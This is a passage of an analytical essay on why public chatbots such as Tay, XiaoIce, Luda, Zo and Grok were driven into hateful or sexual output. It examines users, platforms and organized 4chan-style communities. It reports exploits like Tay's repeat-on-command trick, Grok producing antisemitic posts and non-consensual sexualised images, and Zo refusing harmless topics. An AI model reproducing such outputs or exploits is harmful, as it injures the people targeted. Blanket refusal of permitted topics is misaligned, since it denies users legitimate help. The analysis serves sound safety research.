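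The gap between the United States and the Philippines is statistically significant but very small. An average exchange had 12 words, so the gap amounts to about one extra negative word in every twenty exchanges, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The pandemic may explain some of the gap, since Chin and colleagues point out that the United States led the world in deaths. People who chat in English in Malaysia or the Philippines are also a select group within those countries.

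More importantly, the study doesn't measure abuse. The researchers were studying health, so they first removed toxic and sexually explicit conversations. The study therefore compares fairly polite users, and hostile users could differ much more from country to country.

To see what a difference of that size could do, suppose that hostility towards chatbots follows a bell curve and that one population is on average a tenth of a standard deviation more hostile than another. People at least four standard deviations above the calmer population's average would make up about one in 32,000 of that population and one in 21,000 of the other. They would be about 50% more common in the more hostile population, which is far too small a difference to explain why one bot lasted for years and another for 16 hours. If the populations differed by a full standard deviation, such people would be about 40 times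 as common, but nothing in these data suggests a gap that large.

Differences between services seem bigger. *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* (2025) compares about 8.8 million messages that English-speaking users sent to SimSimi between 2019 and 2022 with about 611,000 from WildChat, a research collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The users came from mostly the same countries, chiefly the United States, Britain and Canada. Google's Perspective, which scores text for toxicity, flagged 4.02 percent of the SimSimi messages and 0.83 percent of the WildChat messages. For insults, the figures were 0.55 and 0.06 percent.

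The paper's overall rates of harmful speech, 7.72 and 1.39 percent, are sums of the category rates. A message that is both toxic and profane counts twice, so the rates for single categories are safer to use. The paper also finds that harmful speech peaks between midnight and six in the morning, but that figure could be high because many people were chatting then. The figures for the five parts of the day add up exactly to the overall rate, so they seem to be shares of all messages rather than of the messages sent in each period.

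Even so, the fivefold difference is hard to attribute to nationality. People use SimSimi anonymously and for fun, whereas ChatGPT users usually want to get something done. Talking about sex seems to be a large part of SimSimi's appeal. *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* (Song et al., 2024), a study of 6.25 million SimSimi exchanges, found that sexual topics made up about 48 percent of harmful speech, far more than politics or sport. A country's users may therefore look polite or foul-mouthed depending on which of its chatbots a researcher studies.

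WildChat's users also had to agree twice to let researchers record them before they could start, and the paper suggests that this may have made them censor themselves. If so, that would give some support to Bright's claim that people behave better when they think someone is watching, which King and colleagues couldn't test. But the comparison can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of wanting help with an essay.

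Perspective's scores are also at best a rough guide to how many users are trying to make a chatbot fail, which was the threat to Tay. A user who swears at SimSimi out of boredom counts as toxic, while one who politely asks a bot to repeat a sentence praising Hitler may not, depending on the sentence.

### How much is culture and how much is rules?

User culture is the weakest of the three explanations. Chinese users mocked XiaoIce, baited each other and organized raids, and Japanese users tried to make Rinna praise Hitler as soon as they heard that it might work. South Korean users traded tips for abusing Luda, which is further evidence against any theory that relies on East Asian users being polite. People may abuse chatbots more often in some countries than in others, but the small differences in the SimSimi study are not evidence of one large enough to explain Tay's failure.

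Chinese censorship had a more visible effect. It shaped what XiaoIce would discuss and what its platforms would allow, and it may have discouraged some users from trying to elicit banned content. It is a good explanation for why XiaoIce made no jokes about Tiananmen, but a much weaker one for why it produced no racist slogans, since censors had less reason to look for those.

The existing evidence can't separate some of these causes. Chat logs look the same whether a person avoids typing insults out of politeness or for fear of losing an account. Language also differs between countries, and it affects which data the bot learned from, how well its filters work and which message boards users can use to spread a trick. Age varies too, since Microsoft aimed Tay at young adults and most of Luda's early users were teenagers. A simple comparison of China with the United States lumps all these causes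 together as culture.

Microsoft was better placed than anyone to separate the effect of culture from the possibility that users had not thought of attacking a chatbot. When Tay failed, the company was running XiaoIce in China and Rinna in Japan, and it had the logs of both. It could have counted the hostile messages each bot received in the week before the news of Tay's failure and in the week after. Language and users' upbringing would have stayed the same within each country, so a sudden rise would have shown how much of the earlier calm was due to users not having thought of it.

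## How does the platform change what hostile users can do?

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe on the same day, but the offensive replies that made the news were tweets. On Kik and GroupMe, only the user or the user's group saw its replies. Publicity alone doesn't seem to explain Tay's failure, because XiaoIce also answered strangers in public on Weibo, where the result was swearing and clutter. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, provides a newer test of publicity's effect, because people can use it both privately and in public threads on X (formerly Twitter).

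### What a platform changes

A platform can affect all four factors that determine the number of known failures, $K = N\,h\,b\,v$: the number of replies ($N$), the share that go to hostile users ($h$), the failure rate under attack ($b$), and the share of bad replies that people learn about and find unacceptable ($v$).

People outside the conversation can see a bot's public reply as soon as it is sent, but they see a private reply only if someone shares it. XiaoIce's users seem to have shared as few as one conversation in 1,700. At that rate, 1,000 bad private replies would produce fewer than one public example on average. Hostile users share much more readily, since they often want a screenshot to post. An audience also gives them more reason to try to provoke bad replies, so publicity probably raises $h$ as well as $v$.

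On Twitter and Weibo, anyone could bring the bot into a conversation by tagging it, and the other people in the thread then got its replies whether they wanted them or not. Global Voices reports that XiaoIce announced millions of conversations on Weibo in 24 hours. In a one-to-one chat, a bot's replies go only to its user.

People also have less to fear when their account is anonymous and easy to replace. Losing a WeChat account is worse because it connects a person to friends and family. But Luda's users needed a Facebook account, which is supposed to carry a real name, and some of them still abused the bot and boasted about it elsewhere. An identifiable account deters only people who expect the operator to check their chats and penalize abuse, as Scatter Lab began doing in 2022.

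The failure rate under attack, $b$, depends heavily on what the bot does with people's words. Tay's "repeat after me" function made an attack almost certain to succeed for anyone who knew about it. Pandorabots, the company behind the chatbot Mitsuku, chose a much safer design, in which bots could remember details within one conversation but a human supervisor had to approve anything they kept for use with other people. Mind Matters' *The New Politically Correct Chatbot Was Worse?* quotes the company's chief executive, Lauren Kunze, as saying that trolls from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt Mitsuku and failed. Kunze had a commercial interest in saying so, and a bot that learns nothing can still give an awful reply. But her account describes failed attacks, while XiaoIce's published record includes almost no such reports.

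A platform's owner can stop an attack by removing the bot. Tencent removed XiaoIce from WeChat within days of its launch there, over Microsoft's loud objections. If one company controls both the bot and the platform, nobody outside that company can remove the bot.

Users can spread a chatbot's replies through screenshots whether the conversation was public or private. Screenshots made Luda's private replies a national scandal and preserved Tay's tweets after Microsoft deleted them. But screenshots of private chats are harder to check. Other people could compare a screenshot of Tay's tweet with the original until it was deleted, while only Scatter Lab could compare a Luda screenshot with the logs.

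| Chatbot and setting | Who saw the replies | Who could bring the bot in | Accounts | Use of people's words | Platform's owner | Known trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce, WeChat groups, 2014 | Group members | Any user, by adding it to a group | Costly to lose | No known reuse before the removal | Tencent | Lewd replies; removal |
| XiaoIce, Weibo, 2014 | Anyone | Anyone who tagged it | Often under invented names | Learning over months | Sina | Obscenity, floods of comments |
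| Tay, Twitter | Anyone | Anyone who tagged it | Free, often under invented names | Repetition on command | Twitter | Hateful tweets; withdrawal |
| Tay, Kik and GroupMe | The user or group | The user or group | Easy to replace on Kik | Presumably as on Twitter | Kik; Microsoft (GroupMe) | No prominent examples |
| Luda, Messenger | The user | The user | Supposed to carry real names | None right away, according to Scatter Lab | Facebook | Sexual abuse and hateful replies, known from screenshots |
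| Zo, Kik at first | The user | Invited users | Easy to replace | Undisclosed | Kik | Remarks on barred topics |
| Grok, public replies on X | Anyone | Anyone who tagged it | Free, often under invented names | Imitation of the thread | Musk's companies | Antisemitic posts, sexualised images |
| Grok, private use | The user | The user | Easy to replace | The user's own conversation | Musk's companies | Sexualised images |

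### Publicity was not enough

Tay ran for a day on three platforms, presumably with much the same program on each, which is about as close as the 2016 cases come to a controlled comparison. If the repeat function worked on Kik, a user there could make Tay repeat a racist sentence, but only that user would see it. Kik accounts were at least as anonymous as Twitter's, so anonymity without an audience doesn't seem to have been enough to cause a scandal. The lack of known examples from Kik is weak evidence, though, because Microsoft never disclosed how many people used Tay on each service, and reporters couldn't search other people's Kik chats as they could search Twitter.

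XiaoIce had the audience on Weibo that Tay lacked on Kik. Microsoft's 2014 rules gave little protection, since a hostile user could follow and tag the bot in seconds. Weibo therefore shared Twitter's main dangers, but as far as anyone knows, it had neither a bot that would post any sentence on command nor a crowd that wanted a bot to post hatred. A large audience has little effect if $h$ or $b$ is close to zero, because the factors in the sum multiply each other.

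Microsoft changed both the bot and the platform for Tay's successor, Zo, which launched on Kik in December 2016 with politics and religion barred as topics. Zo made its remark about the Koran to a BuzzFeed News reporter during a chat about health care, and it also commented on the hunt for Osama bin Laden. The health-care exchange suggests the block mainly screened what users typed and could miss a subject that Zo brought up.

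The block also stopped harmless conversations. Zo refused to discuss the Middle East or the Torah even when a user's remark was friendly, though it would talk about Christianity. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who had chatted with Zo for more than a year, called it "politically correct to the worst possible extreme" in the magazine Quartz.

Zo stayed in service until 2019, and by then Microsoft had also put it on Twitter and Facebook. This suggests that the filters and the gradual release mattered at least as much as Kik's privacy, although the available accounts don't show how much Zo wrote in public. Privacy also doesn't limit how often a hostile user can try. One early conversation with Zo ran to 1,229 turns over almost ten hours.

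### How abuse in a thread affects other people

Public threads also change how people behave by showing them what others have written. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, tested this with 667 paid participants in the United States. Participants first took a five-minute quiz of 15 questions. Half got easy questions, and the rest got questions so hard that they answered fewer than two correctly on average, which put them in a worse mood. Everyone then commented on an article about Hillary Clinton and the 2016 presidential primaries. The first three comments under the article were harmless for half the participants and abusive for the other half.

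Two raters, who did not know which condition a comment came from, marked new comments as trolling if they were offensive, irrelevant or designed to anger people. Among participants who took the easy quiz and saw harmless comments, 35 percent of new comments were trolling. The share was 47 percent with abusive comments alone, 49 percent with the hard quiz alone and 68 percent with both. The researchers assigned people to the conditions in rotation, so differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain the result.

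They also analysed 16.5 million comments on CNN.com. Of the comments that readers flagged as abusive, 26 percent came from people with no flagged comment in any earlier discussion. This makes it more plausible that many of the people who joined in against Tay did not usually post abuse. Newcomers on Twitter could see what others had already made Tay post, whereas Luda's users saw only their own chats on Messenger.

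The effect of other people's comments was not very large, though. Suppose that each comment depends only on the one before it, and that one abusive comment has as much influence as the three in the experiment. For people in a good mood, the long-run share of trolling comments, $s$, then satisfies

$$s = 0.47\,s + 0.35\,(1-s),$$

which gives about 40 percent, compared with 35 percent when people see only harmless comments. Imitation of this kind makes a thread somewhat nastier, but a working trick like Tay's repeat function does far more damage.

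The experiment is also a limited guide to chatbots. Cheng and colleagues required everyone to comment, counted off-topic remarks as trolling, and did not vary whether comments were public or anonymous. Their participants were also writing to other people, and some users may insult a program more freely.

### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, in public replies on X, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Musk had announced four days earlier that his staff had improved Grok significantly.

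The episode seems to have started with an account that was not trying to provoke Grok. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, a troll using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Christian camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok condemned the account and hinted that the surname explained the post. When users asked what this meant, Grok answered with stereotypes about Jews. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that one user then asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jews, and Grok named Hitler. It also reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and that other users got it to write violent rape stories.

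The following Saturday, xAI apologized and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* lists the instructions the company held responsible. Grok was to reply like a human, be engaging, and reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions made the bot follow earlier posts in a thread, however extreme, when it should have refused. In effect, xAI had told Grok to follow the example of earlier posts, as Cheng's participants had done to a much smaller extent.

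NPR points to a different instruction, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". xAI added it over the weekend and removed it on Tuesday, so it must have been active for more than 16 hours. The two explanations therefore probably concern separate changes, and either or both could have contributed. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI quoted in its apology, about not being afraid to offend, was missing from the company's published history of Grok's instructions, so outsiders can't use that history to check xAI's account.

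Either way, the operator's instructions look like the trigger. Before that weekend, X already had neo-Nazi users who could tag Grok. xAI then changed how it told Grok to respond, and the public replies stopped when the company froze the account. Nearly the reverse happened with Rinna in Japan, where the program presumably stayed the same and users started asking about Hitler.

Hostile users still made the result worse by asking loaded questions, and more of them arrived as word spread. But the remark about the surname seems to have originated with Grok. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, since companies first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. The new instructions seem to have made the model more likely to produce hateful material it had already learned.

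X provided both the audience and the threads for Grok to imitate. A chatbot told to match the tone of a message can only return the user's own tone in a private chat, but in a public thread it can pass one person's extremism on to everyone else who reads the replies.

The publicity also affected Grok's next version, Grok 4. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found the joke about "MechaHitler". A bot that can search the web can pick up what its users have made famous without being trained on their messages.

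### Turkey and the limits of a court order

In Turkey, Grok answered users' questions about political and religious figures with vulgar remarks about President Erdogan, the republic's founder Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that a court blocked some of Grok's content over the alleged insults on 9 July and that prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation.

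Turkey's order against Grok was narrow, despite talk of a ban, and people there could still use the bot. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) cites the legal scholar Yaman Akdeniz, who said the authorities had identified about 50 posts.

In September a Turkish court went further and ordered a block on Grok's whole X account. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* reports that X had not enforced the order. Even if X had complied, the order would have stopped only Grok's replies to people who tagged it in posts, and users could still have used the private chatbot built into X. Tencent could remove XiaoIce itself because it owned WeChat, but the Turkish court needed X to cooperate, and X was in the same corporate group as Grok's maker.

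### Sexualised images on request

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok on X to undress women and children in photographs. They didn't need a trick, because X let users enter a prompt under any photo and have the AI alter it (JURIST, *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

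The platform mattered even more here than in July. A stranger could target the person in a photograph even if that person did not use Grok or know about the request. If the stranger asked in a public reply, the person's friends and followers could see both the result and the wording that had produced it. These users harmed the people in the photographs, whereas Tay's attackers had mostly embarrassed Microsoft.

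The company built and released the editing function, so it can't blame hostile users alone. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. None of the three annual risk reports that X had published, as EU law requires, assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". That rating may have been fair for photographs that people upload, but it could not cover new images made on X by Grok, which the report left out.

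X first put the responsibility on users, warning in early January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). This can deter someone who values their account, but a person with a spare one has less to lose. X soon also restricted the editing function. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom, the British media regulator, welcomed the change on 15 January but continued its investigation.

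Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January. It can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. In February it announced an audit of X and Grok in which its researchers would use accounts controlled by Ofcom, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October the regulator had issued no provisional finding against X. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and promised another update before the end of the year.

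On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people in photographs took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the new ban as much as it needed to enforce existing law.

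### Grok on X and in private

In July 2025, Grok's public account posted the antisemitic replies, as the Jewish newspaper The Forward reported. xAI froze that account on Tuesday evening but left the private chat open, so it evidently considered the private version less of a problem. Publicity alone doesn't explain the difference, because xAI wrote separate instructions for the private assistant and for the bot that answers on X. Both sets are in xAI's public collection, which SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes. The underlying model may have been the same, but xAI had told it to behave differently in public.

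Private image generation was not safe either. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (June 2026) reported that xAI's own Grok platform still hosted explicit AI-made pictures. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even after users said the people in them had not consented. The article does not date the tests, so they may have come before some of X's restrictions. Still, Grok could evidently produce such images without a public thread, so restricting public replies would not have been enough to prevent them.

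Private use can also put a chatbot outside a regulator's authority. Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. In February 2026, Ofcom decided it had no jurisdiction over xAI, Grok's maker, in this case, and continued to investigate only X.

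## What do organized communities add to the threat?

An organized community is a group whose members exchange targets, methods and results in a shared place, such as a message board. Once one member finds a weakness in a chatbot and posts it, everyone who reads the post can use it, so members need not be unusually clever or malicious to endanger the chatbot.

Researchers have measured such communities on 4chan, Reddit and other sites. Their studies suggest that people improvise many of these attacks and that a few communities start most of them. Few of the studies concern chatbots, but two analyse conversations with Lee Luda that users posted on a Korean message board.

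### From one find to a thousand users

Many people try things on a bot at the same time. Most attempts fail, but eventually somebody finds a method that works and posts it, usually with a screenshot as proof. Others copy the method and post their own results, and the attention those posts get encourages more attempts.

Suppose that a weakness turns up once in 10,000 attempts, and that 1,000 people make 50 attempts each. The chance that a given person finds it is

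$$1-(1-0.0001)^{50} \approx 0.5\%,$$

so if everyone works alone, about five of the 1,000 will find it. The chance that at least one person does is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Somebody is therefore almost certain to find the weakness whether or not people talk to each other. Sharing raises the number of people who can use it from about five to all 1,000, and lets them start earlier. If everyone keeps the same pace, the first discovery comes on average after about ten attempts each, which leaves about 40,000 attempts that can all succeed. Without sharing, the roughly five people who find the weakness would typically do so about halfway through, with about 125 attempts left in total.

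The example assumes that attempts are independent, that everyone is equally skilled and that all 1,000 people read the post at once. If only one in ten reads it, about 4,000 attempts can still succeed.

The most doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent, because people tend to try the same obvious things. If nine attempts in ten repeat one that has already failed, only 5,000 of the 50,000 are new, and the chance of a discovery drops to 39 percent. A message board could reduce this repetition, because members can see what has failed, or increase it, because they like to imitate each other.

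Sharing matters more when skill is unequal. Suppose ten of the 1,000 people each have a one in 100 chance per attempt and the other 990 have none. The chance that somebody finds the weakness is still about 99 percent, but the 990 could use it only if someone told them about it.

A bot that learns from its users can spread one person's abuse without any message board. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that traced the 4chan threads about Tay, reprints a comment from a developer whose own chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he activated it. Judging from the logs, the source was one particularly vitriolic user. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that one persistent person can be enough to make a bot abusive toward everyone if it repeats what it learns from one user to the others.

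Getting a chatbot to say something terrible was evidently also a good way to hold attention on /pol/, the 4chan politics board where people shared the instructions for Tay. Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016), who studied the board in *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, point out that 4chan has no likes or votes, so posters can get a response only by provoking replies. In the summer of 2016, half of the board's threads had seven posts or fewer. One thread about Tay drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots, according to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*.

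Know Your Meme puts the first /pol/ post about Tay at around 2 pm Eastern time, which matches the blogger's 11:00 if his timestamps are in Pacific time. In that case, if Tay's midnight sign-off was in Eastern time, the bot stayed online for about four hours after the instructions appeared. It would be seven hours if both times were in the same zone.

### Was the attack on Tay planned?

In a planned campaign, people choose a target and a method in advance and divide up the work, as the Chinese board Diba did with its six teams. In loose copying, each person acts on what someone else has just posted, without a plan. The term "coordinated abuse" covers both, but many readers of Microsoft's phrase "coordinated attack" probably imagined a planned campaign.

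The public evidence on Tay fits loose copying much better than a planned campaign. People baited the bot at random for hours, and someone found the repeat function by accident. CNN (2016) reports that others found a different way to trick Tay into agreeing with hateful statements. These methods look like the results of many people trying whatever occurred to them, though a planned campaign might also have used several. There was some organization, since a post on 4chan had encouraged readers to flood Tay with abuse. People may also have made plans in private that nobody has published.

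Researchers who study attacks from such boards have had trouble with the same distinction. They call an attack on another site's community a raid. Hine and colleagues describe raids from /pol/ as "semi-organized". Typically, someone posts a link to a YouTube video or a Twitter hashtag with the words "you know what to do". The thread then fills with screenshots of the target's reaction, and members share fake accounts for others to use. *You Know What to Do* (Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues, 2018) describes organized efforts by "ad-hoc mobs", a phrase that fits the attack on Tay quite well.

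The difference affects how much warning an operator gets, because a planned campaign takes time to prepare and somebody may notice. In *A First Look at Zoombombing*, Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020) looked for such warning signs in attacks on online meetings during the first seven months of 2020. They found 123 threads on 4chan and 95 tweets that invited strangers to disrupt a meeting. The meeting was already happening in 93 percent of the 4chan cases and 98 percent of the Twitter cases, so there was almost nothing to detect in advance.

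Most of these calls came from insiders (70 percent on 4chan and 82 percent on Twitter), often students who wanted strangers to disrupt their own class. They could share the password, and some told the attackers which classmates' names to use. The same could happen with an invitation-only chatbot, because any user could post a working attack or lend out an account.

A planned attack on an AI system can also fail. On 22 September 2016, a thread on /pol/ proposed "Operation Google", responding to Google's announcement of software to detect abusive comments. Members were to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies, so that the software would either miss the slurs or learn to block the companies' names. Hine and colleagues found that the word "google" rose to more than five times its normal rate on /pol/ that day, but the surge ended within four days. On Twitter, the campaign's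 most popular hashtag appeared in only 5 of the 3 million tweets they sampled from its busiest day. This was a 1 percent sample, so there were probably around 500 such tweets in total that day.

Participants in Operation Google had to keep up their effort without seeing its effect on Google's software. Tay answered within seconds, and each person could post the result. This difference may explain why an improvised attack on Tay did more damage than a planned one on Google, although Google's system was also a harder target.

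### How do researchers detect a raid?

A raid leaves few direct traces, because calling for one openly is against 4chan's rules. Hine and colleagues therefore checked whether comments on YouTube videos coincided in time with posts in the /pol/ threads that linked to them. They used 19,568 videos linked in 10,809 threads, and rescaled time so that 0 was when someone posted the link and 1 was the last post in the thread.

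For 14 percent of the videos, commenting peaked while the thread was active. The period studied was 20 times as long as the thread, so about 5 percent of peaks would fall within the thread by chance. The excess is therefore real, but raids aren't necessarily the cause. People like to link to new videos, which get many comments anyway.

The researchers then measured how closely the two conversations were synchronized. For every pair of a /pol/ post at time $x_i$ and a YouTube comment at time $y_j$, they calculated the delay $y_j - x_i$, then looked for the delay around which the pairs clustered most densely. This delay should be close to zero if the same people are posting on /pol/ and commenting on YouTube, or if people on the two sites are reacting to each other immediately.

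Videos with more hateful comments during the thread's lifetime tended to have delays closer to zero. Videos that shared many commenters with another video were also more closely synchronized with their threads, which suggests that the same accounts took part in several raids. Together these results are fairly good evidence that /pol/ was raiding YouTube, but the researchers don't claim to be able to tell whether any particular video was a target.

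In *TUBERAIDER*, Saeed, Papadamou and colleagues (2023) built a program that tries to identify which community was behind a raid. It looks for a peak in comments after someone posts a link, and then for words typical of each community. The program flagged 700 videos as likely targets. It identified the community where the link had appeared with more than 75 percent accuracy, but that figure doesn't show how many of the peaks were attacks.

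In an early trial using vocabulary alone, the method correctly identified 85 percent of videos linked from forums for "incels" (men who blame women for their lack of a partner), but only 25 percent of those from /pol/. Evidently /pol/ users' comments were much harder to recognize by their words. A chatbot's operator would have the same difficulty identifying an organized community from the messages its bot received.

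The number of accounts in an attack can overstate the number of people behind it. *Hate Raids on Twitch* (Han, Seering and colleagues, 2023) examines attacks on a livestreaming site in which dozens of accounts suddenly fill a streamer's chat with hateful messages. Over two weeks in September 2021, the researchers found 60 raids in 57 of the 9,664 popular channels they monitored. Half of the raided channels faced at least 32 accounts, and most raids were over within 16 seconds. The accounts were automated and mostly disposable, so one person could have controlled every account in a raid.

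A person with a script could similarly make all 50,000 attempts in the worked example alone.

The attackers on Twitch also didn't need a grievance against their targets. Nearly all the raids contained racism against Black people, but only about one in ten of the raided streamers was Black. Some attackers did seek out particular groups, probably through the labels streamers use to describe themselves. Others sent the same text to any streamer they found.

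### A few communities start most conflicts

Reddit is divided into thousands of communities, each with its own topic, so researchers can see where conflicts begin. Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues analysed 40 months of activity in 36,000 of these communities in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (2018). They looked for posts in one community that linked to a discussion in another, then checked whether members of the first community went there to comment.

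The researchers compared each linked discussion with a similar one from the same community and time that had no link, to separate the effect of the link from ordinary traffic. Comments by members of the linking community rose 8.8-fold on average in the linked discussions and 1.6-fold in the others. They counted a link as a mobilization if the rise was more than 1.6-fold, which gave 22,075 cases. In 1,809 of these, the post with the link was hostile towards its target.

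Less than 1 percent of the communities that posted links started 74 percent of these hostile mobilizations, and less than 0.1 percent started 38 percent. A target's safety therefore depends heavily on whether a few particular communities notice it. A chatbot could have millions of users for years without attracting their attention.

The communities involved also tended to discuss similar topics, even when they held opposing views. This fits the idea that language helped protect XiaoIce, because communities can only argue with posts they can read. Nearly every post on /pol/ was in English, although its users came from all over the world.

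The people who posted the hostile links were more active in their community than comparable members. Those who followed the links and joined the conflict were less active than comparable members and had used more angry words in earlier comments. If attacks on chatbots follow the same pattern, an operator can't estimate the threat by counting dedicated trolls, because casual members will do much of the damage.

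Kumar and colleagues studied arguments between people and sorted the posts with a program that judged hostility correctly in about 80 percent of test cases. Their method also misses anything people arranged outside Reddit. But the concentration is so strong that errors of this size are unlikely to explain it.

### Teachers and learners

Tay's repeat function was so simple that one post was enough to explain it. Methods that take some skill have to be taught, and two recent studies have measured this teaching in communities that use AI image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

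*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from one such community on 4chan between June and November 2025. Only 1.3 percent of the posts offered instruction or technical resources. More than 95 percent of posts were anonymous, so the study could follow individuals over time only among the 391 people who used a name. Of these, 71 started out doing something else and later began posting their own pictures. Forty of the 71 had been in contact with a teacher before they made that change. People who already meant to start were probably more likely to ask for help, so the contact may not have caused the change.

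Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found a similar pattern in 80,366 posts from another 4chan board in early 2026. A small group of productive members kept the board going and passed their knowledge on to newcomers.

Both communities use AI against other people, whereas Tay's attackers mostly wanted to see what the bot would say. But in these communities, as in attacks on chatbots, a small amount of teaching can spread a skill widely. If even a few people on a message board enjoy explaining how to get past a chatbot's filter, the members can do more than their average skill suggests.

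### What Luda's users showed each other

Luda's users gathered in the "Lee Luda Gallery" on DC Inside, a large Korean site similar to Reddit. In *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 639 posts from 1 to 8 January 2021 that contained screenshots of conversations with the bot. They stopped at 8 January because trolls then began arriving in large numbers, so their sample mostly shows how Luda's early followers behaved before the scandal made the bot famous.

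Affection was more common than abuse. In 42 percent of the posts, the user treated Luda as a romantic partner or a friend. About 14 percent showed sexual perversion or harassment, and almost 10 percent contained hate speech or controversial social issues. The rest were introductions, simple games and conversations that fitted no other category.

The researchers also used the title of each post to judge whether the user was testing the bot, and for what.

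| Apparent purpose | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 314 | 49.1% |
| Technical test, such as typos or repeated messages | 114 | 17.8% |
| Views on social issues | 72 | 11.3% |
| Dating game, or "taming" the bot into submission | 64 | 10.0% |
| Reaction to hate speech or sexual harassment | 54 | 8.5% |
| Private information | 21 | 3.3% |

About half of the posts involved some kind of test, and a third involved something other than a technical test. Even in a community that the researchers describe as a fandom, users often searched for weaknesses. Some got sexual replies without using any explicit words that the filter could have caught.

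People also found problems by accident. Some asked Luda about everyday things, such as the address for a chicken delivery, and it answered with what looked like somebody's private information. Sometimes Luda brought up controversial subjects before the user did. Users who hadn't been testing the bot posted these replies in astonishment, while some testers presented such replies as if Luda had wanted to give them. Both kinds of post showed the rest of the gallery what the bot could be made to do.

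*Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a second paper on the same posts, compares how people spoke to Luda with how they spoke about it to the gallery. In 16 percent of the posts the user was "double-faced", which usually meant being warm towards Luda in the chat and mocking it in the post's title. Only 8 percent were clearly warm in both. These shares are rough because the researchers could not judge the user's sincerity in more than half of the posts, and they agreed least often about which users were double-faced.

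The result still matters for estimating the number of hostile users from a company's logs, which contain the friendly conversation but not the mocking title. A company that labelled its chats as friendly or hostile would count many double-faced users as friendly, so its figure for $h$, the share of replies that go to hostile users, would be too low.

These shares don't apply to Luda's users as a whole, because the sample contains only 639 posts from one message board, while the bot had hundreds of thousands of users, and people chose which screenshots to publish. But it is a good sample of what a gallery member would have seen that week, which is what matters for how a method spreads.

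### Critics and devoted users

Some people who try to make a bot say something hateful want the company to fix the bot. Public criticism of Luda's hateful replies, for instance, helped lead to its suspension and a better second version. A critic and a hostile user may type the same question, so the 11 percent that Cho and colleagues report for tests on social issues probably includes both.

Sharing helps critics for the same reason it helps attackers. One person's screenshot may be a fluke or a fake, but if others ask the same question and get the same answer, the company has to take the problem seriously.

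Communities also include people who are fond of the bot. Luda's gallery had many such users, some of them deeply moved by their conversations, but there is no sign that they prevented the abuse. Each chat was private, so they could hardly have intervened in anyone else's.

At least some of Tay's admirers liked it because of what its attackers had made it say, and they wanted Microsoft to leave it that way. When Microsoft began deleting tweets and seemed to be editing the bot's answers, people protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay, according to the AI Incident Database. Know Your Meme reports that fans of the original Tay called the changes censorship. Members of /pol/ drew Tay as a girl in Nazi uniform, and these pictures became more popular after Microsoft's changes.

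### Why recruited testers tend to miss this

A company that recruits people to test a chatbot usually gives each of them separate access and collects their conversations. In the worked example, 100 such testers making 50 attempts each (5,000 in total) would have a 39 percent chance of finding the weakness. This assumes that they try as hard as the crowd would, but most testers have no reason to because nobody is waiting to see their screenshots.

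Recruitment may also change how people behave. Cho and colleagues decided against recruiting subjects or using questionnaires because they wanted to see what anonymous users did when no researcher was involved. As a result, they could not ask those users what they had meant. A company's testers know that the company will read what they type, so someone who would enjoy "taming" a chatbot in front of an anonymous audience may well behave politely in a trial.

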